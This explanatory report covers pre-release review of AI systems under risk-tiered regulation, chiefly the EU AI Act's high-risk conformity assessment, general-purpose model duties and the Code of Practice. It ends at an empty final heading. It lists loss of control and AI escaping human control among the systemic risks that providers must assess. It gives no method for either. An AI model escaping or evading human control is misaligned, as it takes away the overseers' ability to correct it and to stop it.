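# Pre-release review of AI systems and its interaction with risk-tiered regulation

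## How do risk tiers differ from review before release?

Risk-tiered regulation and pre-release review are two ways for governments to act on artificial intelligence before it does harm. Under risk-tiered regulation, a law sorts AI products into categories by the harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the more dangerous categories. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the best-known example, bans a handful of uses, sets requirements for a "high-risk" class and leaves most other systems alone. In pre-release review, a government or another outside body examines a particular product before its developer releases it. Medicines and aircraft have gone through such reviews for decades, but the practice is new for AI and has concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

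A risk tier determines which duties apply to a product, while review before release determines who has to examine the product before it goes out. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) traces the Act's tiers to an abstract risk assessment, in which the EU legislator and the European Commission (the EU's executive) decided in general terms which kinds of system are dangerous, leaving companies to work out where their own products fall. A reviewer instead judges a single product on evidence about it. A law can therefore have elaborate tiers but no outside reviewer, because each company checks itself, and a government can review products without sorting them into tiers.

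The usual precedent for review before release is American drug law. In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common strep medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI on similar lines, recounts how Congress responded with a 1938 law that made firms submit evidence of safety and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a new drug. Amendments in 1962 extended that to 180 days and added clinical trials of effectiveness.

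### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the trained network, and an AI system is the product built on it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found that the definitions leave the boundary between the two ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By that definition, the network behind a chatbot is a model, and the chatbot, with its chat window and any tools its maker has attached, is a system.

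The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the roles in the EU AI Act. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for private non-professional use. Placing on the market means first making the system or model available in the EU, and most of the Act's pre-market duties are tied to that moment. The Act's 2026 amendment left these definitions unchanged, as the July 2026 consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

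Suppose a bank screens job applicants with software that a vendor built on a large lab's model. The lab is the model's provider, the vendor is the system's provider, and the bank is the deployer. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that duties can apply at both the model and the system level. A lab that sells only finished products still has the model duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer that markets a system built on its own model has also placed the model on the market.

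Whether a regulator acts on an AI model or on the service built on it affects which problems get fixed. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may well have stayed embedded in the model, which the disclosures didn't change.

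### Five points of comparison

Five features describe any risk-tiered or pre-release review regime: what triggers it, who examines the system, what they examine, when they do it, and what consequences the result can have.

Regimes differ most in what triggers their requirements. The AI Act's high-risk class has a use-based trigger, which depends on what the product is for. The class covers AI in certain products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, plus a list of sensitive uses. The Act determines a system's "intended purpose" from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so identical software can fall into different tiers depending on how its provider describes it. Providers of systems on the sensitive-use list may also avoid the high-risk class by judging that their system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of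 "risk hacking" here. Providers have room to do this because the Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's guidelines give a method for calculating risk.

A capability-based trigger depends on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. As Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even deployed it. Governments have therefore fallen back on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a stand-in they can know in advance. The AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's 2025 frontier law sets its threshold at 10^26. Belfield puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, which is twice the EU's threshold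 and a fifth of California's.

Training compute is an increasingly crude proxy for what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute-threshold regimes, found that all of them count training compute and none attaches any obligation to inference, the computation a finished model uses when it runs. The same model can do more with better tools and more time to work on each problem, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

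The alternative is to measure capability directly. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs officials to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from China's World Internet Conference, also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold. Measured capability tracks the danger more closely than compute does, but the approach is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing.

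An examiner can review either the model or a system built on it, and reviewing one gives only limited information about the other. A test of whether a model can find software vulnerabilities is relevant to every product built on that model, but it provides little evidence of how one of those products treats loan applicants. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that a developer can document known biases in its training data but probably can't predict how a bank's use of the model in Frankfurt creates different risks from a bank's use in London. Examining the system has the opposite limitation, because the examiner sees the model only in the one setting the system's builder chose.

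The examiner can be the developer, a private assessor or the government. The developer knows the product best but also has the most to gain from a pass. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts how often each appears in the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer (the sample includes the EU but not the US or China). Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 provide for self-assessment, 30 allow assessment by an independent third party and 30 assign it to a national authority, with some provisions falling into more than one category. Who examines the system may matter less than it seems, though, because most of the provisions that call for safety testing don't define what counts as failing.

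Laws and proposals differ on when duties begin, from before training to the day of sale. The AI Act leaves research, testing and development outside its scope until someone places the model or system on the market or puts it into service, with an exception for testing in real-world conditions. That made sense when products did nothing until customers had them, but AI companies now use their own unreleased models at work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a system that speeds up the building of its successor. The company can call this research and development, even though the system is already in operation. The paper suggests triggering duties by function, for instance when a system has access to sensitive infrastructure or does work the company relies on. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring a regulator's authorisation before training, partly because a model can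 be stolen as soon as it exists.

### What the result can do

The last point of comparison is the legal effect of the examination, with the possible effects listed from weakest to strongest.

1. Voluntary testing: the developer may submit a model and may release it whatever the testers find. Under the June 2026 US order, developers can give the government up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Taft reports.
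2. Notification: the developer must disclose certain things and can then go ahead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that rest on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.
3. Mandatory evaluation without a veto: the developer must test but needs nobody's consent to release. The AI Act requires adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for general-purpose models with systemic risk.
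4. Power to block: release is lawful unless the government steps in. A US Senate draft would create such a power, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
5. Approval required: release is unlawful until an authority agrees. New drugs in the United States work this way.

The top two rungs differ in what happens if the agency does nothing, since the product can be released under a power to block but stays off the market under an approval regime. A power to block also puts the burden of acting on the government, and a bill's drafter can make that burden heavy. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill under which the government could prohibit a release only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage,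 or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

Approval also changes how firms behave long before the regulator decides. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto, and argue that each strengthens the other. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is probably higher than their own, and they cooperate because they will need its approval again for their next product. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish approval from the EU's conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment resembles approval in that selling a high-risk system without one is illegal, but in many cases the provider carries it out itself, without needing an official's approval.

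Many bodies with the skill to examine AI systems lack the power to act on what they find. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models in depth, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it has no statutory mandate. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU has one that can act on its findings, the Commission's AI Office.

A review scheme that is voluntary on paper can be stricter in practice. In June 2026, within two weeks of the voluntary US order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and the company switched both off for all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government relied on export controls, which are separate from the review scheme. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concluded that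 the voluntary process was "a licensing system in disguise" and that companies which refuse testing will probably face retaliation. The episode is weak evidence of retaliation, since Anthropic says it had worked with officials on testing the model and had received assurances that the model was safe. But it does show that a developer can cooperate fully with the review scheme and still lose the right to sell.

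### Where tiers and review meet, and where they miss

Governments can combine the two by using tiers to decide which products need review, so examiners don't have to look at everything. US medical device law reserves its full approval process for the riskiest class of device. *Certified Safe* would similarly require certification only for models planned to exceed a large compute threshold. Belfield sketches a gradual version, in which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments and independent test results, and eventually need a regulator's decision before releasing high-risk models.

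A review that selects models by compute or cyber skill would miss a small model that ranks job applications, because a filter catches only what it measures. The AI Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use (a compliance guide, *Provider (EU AI Act)*, gives an SAP recruiting tool as its example), so the application-ranking tool is high-risk however weak its model is. That is reasonable, because a weak model can discriminate against thousands of applicants.

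A developer might offer a very capable model as a general assistant without assigning it any use on the high-risk list, even though the model may be able to help with a serious cyberattack. A purely use-based law would impose no duties until a customer put the model to a listed use, and the duties would then concern that use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls process-based rules like the AI Act's both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and these two products show how one statute can be both.

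The EU responded by adding a separate tier for general-purpose models. This tier is based on capability and applies alongside the high-risk class. Few other jurisdictions have done the same. Schwab and colleagues found that the high-risk classification has spread to other jurisdictions in their sample, but none has adopted the general-purpose model category by name. Only six of the 136 evaluation provisions they mapped are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model.

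## What must a high-risk AI system pass before it is sold in the EU?

As of early December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require providers to put high-risk AI systems through its pre-market checks. The first checks were due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most providers of systems for the listed uses will assess their own systems. Only some biometric systems, and products whose own safety law requires it, will need approval from an outside body.

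### The Act's tiers

The AI Act's strictest tier is a ban on certain practices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, lists them all in Article 5. They include manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, predicting crime from profiling alone, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. These bans have applied since February 2025.

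Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even if a provider never intended its image generator to produce such output, the bans apply if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't built in adequate safeguards. Providers of image generators therefore have to examine their safeguards before release, whatever the system's risk tier.

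Article 5 also bars police from using live facial recognition and other real-time remote identification in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims or stopping an imminent attack. Each permitted use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. This approval requirement applies to each use of the system, not to its sale.

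High-risk systems form the next tier, and below them Article 50 sets transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. A high-risk system that talks to people must meet both the transparency duties and the high-risk requirements.

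All other AI systems, such as spam filters, face almost no requirements under the Act. Their providers and professional users must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the 2026 amendment they no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of it. General-purpose models have their own tier.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

To enter the high-risk class by the product route, a system must meet two conditions. It must be a product under one of the safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A component now counts as a safety component only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience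 doesn't count unless its failure would be dangerous. A product also falls outside this route if it needs outside assessment only for something like radio interference.

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use under Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only the uses named within each area are high-risk. In essential services, for instance, scoring people's creditworthiness is high-risk but detecting financial fraud isn't. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, but it can't add a ninth area by itself.

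For a provider to use the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, Article 6(3) requires one of four conditions to hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
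- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Recruitment software that sorts applications by file format could probably use the exemption, but software that scores the applicants almost certainly couldn't.

Nobody outside the company approves the exemption beforehand. The provider documents its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database, and hands over the documentation if a national authority asks for it. Until 2026 the Act also required the database entry to include a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. The EU's amending regulation deleted that requirement, so the entry will show which of the four conditions the provider relied on but not why. This makes the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn of harder for outsiders to spot.

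The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples of which systems are and aren't high-risk. But the guidelines were still in draft in mid-June, when the law firm Arthur Cox described them in *EU AI Act* (2026).

### What the provider must prepare

Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself. The vendor of the applicant-ranking software would start with risk management under Article 9. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate the risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so the vendor chooses its own unless a technical standard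 supplies one.

Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting of use, so a ranking tool trained only on American applicants might not be suitable for assessing German ones. The provider has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. That can require data on ethnicity or health, for example, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The amended Act allows providers to use such data for this purpose if no other data would work, but they must delete it afterwards.

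Before release, the vendor must also compile technical documentation. Article 11 and Annex IV require it to cover the system's design choices, the source of its training data, its test logs and signed test reports, its risk management system and its known performance limits. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs. The vendor must keep these event logs for at least six months and the documentation for ten years.

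Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions to state how accurate the system is and in what circumstances it could cause harm. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that the people using it can oversee it. A recruiter using hiring software, for example, must be able to understand its limits, override its rankings and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate for police or border work.

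Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes resistance to attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data or crafting inputs that cause the model to make mistakes.

Article 17 also requires the company as a whole to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reporting and about ten other matters, with named people responsible for them.

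### Who carries out the assessment

With the evidence in place, someone has to check it. Article 43 decides who that is.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
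| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product's own safety law designates, with the AI requirements added |

Self-assessment follows the three steps in Annex VI. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider doesn't have to send the documentation to anyone, so the applicant-ranking tool could go on sale without any outsider having examined it, although a national authority can demand the documentation at any time afterwards.

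Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

Assessment by a notified body follows Annex VII and is much more thorough. The body examines the provider's quality management system and then the documentation for the AI system. It gets full access to the training and testing data where necessary. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can look inside the trained model only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed.

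If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I products, and then carries out periodic audits. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. A provider whose training data caused the failure must retrain the system before reapplying.

A biometric system that must take this route can't go on the market if the notified body refuses it, which is close to an approval regime. One difference is that the provider chooses the notified body. To limit shopping around for a lenient one, the Act requires the provider to declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another, and requires notified bodies to tell each other about refusals. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority (the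 public body that polices products on sale) reviews it instead of a notified body.

A market surveillance authority can allow a high-risk system onto the market in its own country for a limited period before the assessment is finished. It can do this only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or protecting life, and only after concluding that the system meets the requirements.

Regulated products go through the procedure in their own safety law, and the assessor checks the AI requirements as part of it. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid using an outside assessor, called a notified body, by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI requirements. The 2026 amendment clarifies that adding an AI safety component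 doesn't by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. If a system is both a regulated product and on the Annex III list, it follows the product procedure.

Notified bodies need a designation for the kind of AI they assess. The amended Act has separate codes for eleven product laws and three kinds of biometric system, plus codes for the underlying technology, including one for emerging types such as AI agents. To avoid a shortage of notified bodies, the Act lets those that already assess products under the listed safety laws assess the AI in them too, if their existing designation covered certain points of independence and competence. They must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 of the regulation describes this interim power as lasting 18 months, but the article itself sets only the application deadline. An 18-month limit would end the power about six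 months before the product rules start.

After a system passes its assessment, three formal steps remain. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance. It then attaches the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, with the notified body's number if one took part in the assessment. A purely digital system can carry a digital marking. Finally, providers of Annex III systems register themselves and the system in the EU database. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

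### When a change requires a new assessment

AI products often change after release, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment for any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The vendor of the ranking tool could fix a typo in the menu without a new assessment, but would need one to start selling the tool for deciding promotions, because that would change its intended purpose. The vendor would probably also need one if it replaced the underlying language model without having planned for the change, and the new model ranked some groups of applicants less accurately.

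Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provider therefore does not have to repeat the whole procedure each time the system updates itself. This rule also gives the provider a reason to describe future changes as broadly as it can.

Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the documentation and decides whether a later change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, so it can object to an overly broad plan for future changes. Under self-assessment, the company making the change decides whether it requires a new assessment.

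A company that substantially modifies another company's system becomes its provider and takes on the assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new one enough documentation to assess compliance, information on known failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider avoids these duties if it clearly states that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. When a vendor builds on another company's model, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and access the model's supplier will provide.

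### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" and "acceptable", which give engineers little guidance, into testable instructions. The European Commission requests a standard, and the European standards organisations draft it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the finished text against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

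From then on, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets whichever requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), and an authority that disagrees would have to show why. Standards are optional, but a provider that doesn't use them has to describe in detail how it met the requirements otherwise. For biometric systems and some products, as the table shows, following standards also allows the provider to assess the system itself. If standards don't arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect.

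The standards missed their original deadline. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk requirements were due to begin. The timeline projected delivery in the second half of 2026.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations drafting the standards, decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard whenever the earlier consultation of national members and stakeholders went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation must then wait for the next version, so companies may start with a text that has flaws the drafters already know about.

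The first standard, EN 18286, deals with quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard covers how a company organises its compliance work, not how accurate or secure a system must be, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything". A biometric provider can't qualify for self-assessment by using this standard alone.

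Standards on the system requirements were further behind. Two CEN-CENELEC drafts, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, went out for consultation in May 2026. Publication of the cybersecurity standard was then planned for January 2027. If it moves from adoption to citation as quickly as EN 18286, which took about three months, it could be usable well before December 2027, though the record so far is a reason for caution.

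These documents will largely determine what compliance means in practice, so it matters who writes them and how openly. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process. On 27 November 2026, she asked it to be more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

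### What the 2026 regulation changed

According to the European Union's regulation, the postponement had two causes. Standards were late, and member states were slow to set up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. Providers therefore faced requirements without the technical instructions for meeting them and, in some countries, without the bodies meant to supervise compliance.

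The new dates delay the requirements by 16 months for Annex III systems and by 12 months for regulated products. The dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if some standards are still missing. Providers would then have to devise and justify their own solutions, and biometric providers would have to use a notified body unless the Commission had issued common specifications.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39, a provider that lawfully sells even one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

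A vendor that released its ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it to new customers in 2029 without a conformity assessment. This rewards companies for releasing early and may discourage them from redesigning a flawed product, because a significant redesign makes all the requirements apply at once. Software that changes often will probably lose the exemption fairly soon. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed.

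Until 2026, AI in machinery had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which lists products to which almost none of the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards until machinery has its own.

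The aim is to provide the same level of protection under one law instead of two. Whether this works depends on how the Commission drafts the new requirements, because its mandate is to add "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act's risk management and data rules also protect fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. That difference probably matters more for a machine that monitors the workers around it than for a robot arm's emergency stop.

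For products that remain in Section A, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent or better protection and overall protection doesn't fall. These include duties on risk management, data, documentation, oversight and quality management. The Commission must specify the products and duties by 2 August 2027, and the European Parliament or the Council can block its proposals. Annex III systems that aren't regulated products don't qualify for these limits.

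### The Commission's own part in pre-market assessment

Recital 35 of the same regulation makes the Commission responsible for the "pre-market conformity assessments" of some systems. The binding text, Article 75(1e), makes the AI Office responsible but requires the Commission to entrust the tests and assessments to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

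The role covers only systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. One group is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. This group excludes regulated products, critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. The other group is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act.

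A system in either group needs a pre-market assessment from the AI Office only if it is also high-risk and requires an outside assessor. Very few systems do, because biometrics is the only Annex III area in which an outside assessor can be compulsory. Examples are an emotion-recognition service that a large lab builds on its own model, or a feature on a very large video platform that reads users' emotions from their faces. Even these don't need the AI Office's assessment if the provider fully applies harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself. Platform systems have no exclusion for regulated products, so a platform feature that also counted as a medical device might need the assessment, though the regulation doesn't address that case.

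The Commission's assessment role would not normally cover a lab's general chatbot or a hiring tool that the lab built on its own model. The lab would assess the hiring tool itself before sale, and the AI Office would supervise the tool once it was on sale. If the Commission extended outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses, its own role would automatically grow.

The role has had no compulsory cases so far, because biometric systems don't have to be assessed under the Act until 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether any provider has asked for an assessment early. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that pre-market conformity assessment was on the agenda when the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 17 September 2026. This suggests that officials are preparing for the work, but it doesn't show that the AI Office has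 overseen an assessment.

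## Does the EU review the most capable models before they are released?

A developer can release even its most capable model in the EU without permission, but the AI Act requires it to tell the Commission about the model, test it and reduce its risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to such models, require changes and, in urgent cases, keep one off the market. These powers are separate from the conformity assessment of high-risk systems. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

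### Which models the strictest rules cover

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act uses this term for large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, AI that escapes human control, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards.

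Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers include a common method of estimating this total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Later fine-tuning also counts towards the total.

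A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so under the guidelines they are expected to estimate the total computing power before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. The provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides whether to accept this.

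The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission's guidance on the Act lists criteria such as the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users and access to tools. Designation could therefore cover a model that needed little training compute but becomes dangerous when connected to certain software. The Commission can also change the threshold or add new ones.

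Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models and the computers that hold them against attack. The article doesn't require providers to wait for the AI Office to check their work before release. According to Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should evaluate a model in particular before it first goes on the market.

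### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 leaves many details unspecified, including how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing is voluntary. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out a process that signatories must complete before release.

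A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, a document describing how it will assess and control systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks, gathers evidence about them through tests and other research, and estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it could be. The Code requires every assessment to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

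The signatory then has to decide whether the risks are acceptable. Its framework must define measurable capability levels for each of the four compulsory risks, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. The Code calls these levels "systemic risk tiers", but the signatory sets them itself and, unlike the Act's tiers, they have no legal force. A signatory might, for example, set a level at which a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or its safeguards fail.

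If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory can't go ahead with the release. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict the model, or hold it back. But the signatory itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, using limits that it chose. The AI Office can challenge those limits, but the Code doesn't require the office to endorse them beforehand.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the model is about as safe as a comparable earlier model in that respect, or safer. It can also do without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The signatory chooses the evaluators, and they cannot stop the release.

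The Code also requires a signatory to name the people responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of that commitment, distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The signatory's framework must describe who fills each role, and the signatory must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The study includes a detailed checklist for allocating the roles because it found that this most needed clarification.

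The results go into a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the outside evaluators' findings. It must also justify the decision to release the model and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report isn't automatically public, but signatories must publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

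| When | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the compute threshold | Notify the Commission (the Act requires this of non-signatories too) |
| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release | Finalise its framework, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days |
| Before release | Complete the full risk assessment and find the risks acceptable |
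| By the day of release | Give the AI Office the model report |
| Up to 15 business days after release | Send the full report, if it was delayed in good faith and the AI Office had an interim one by release |

The interim report must at least explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how the wider risk situation has changed. A lab that releases a model on Monday 1 March 2027 could send the full evidence as late as 22 March, after customers had been using the model for three weeks. A signatory that reports on time can still send its report on the day of release, so the AI Office may have no time to study it before the model is released. The timetable is designed for supervision after release, with some early warning.

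### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it wouldn't sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. The Commission later wrote on its AI Act help site that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it.

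A provider that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which in practice means explaining to the Commission how its own methods satisfy Article 55. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing those methods with the Code's measures and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Another advantage of signing is that the Commission can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. But signing doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

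### What the AI Office can demand

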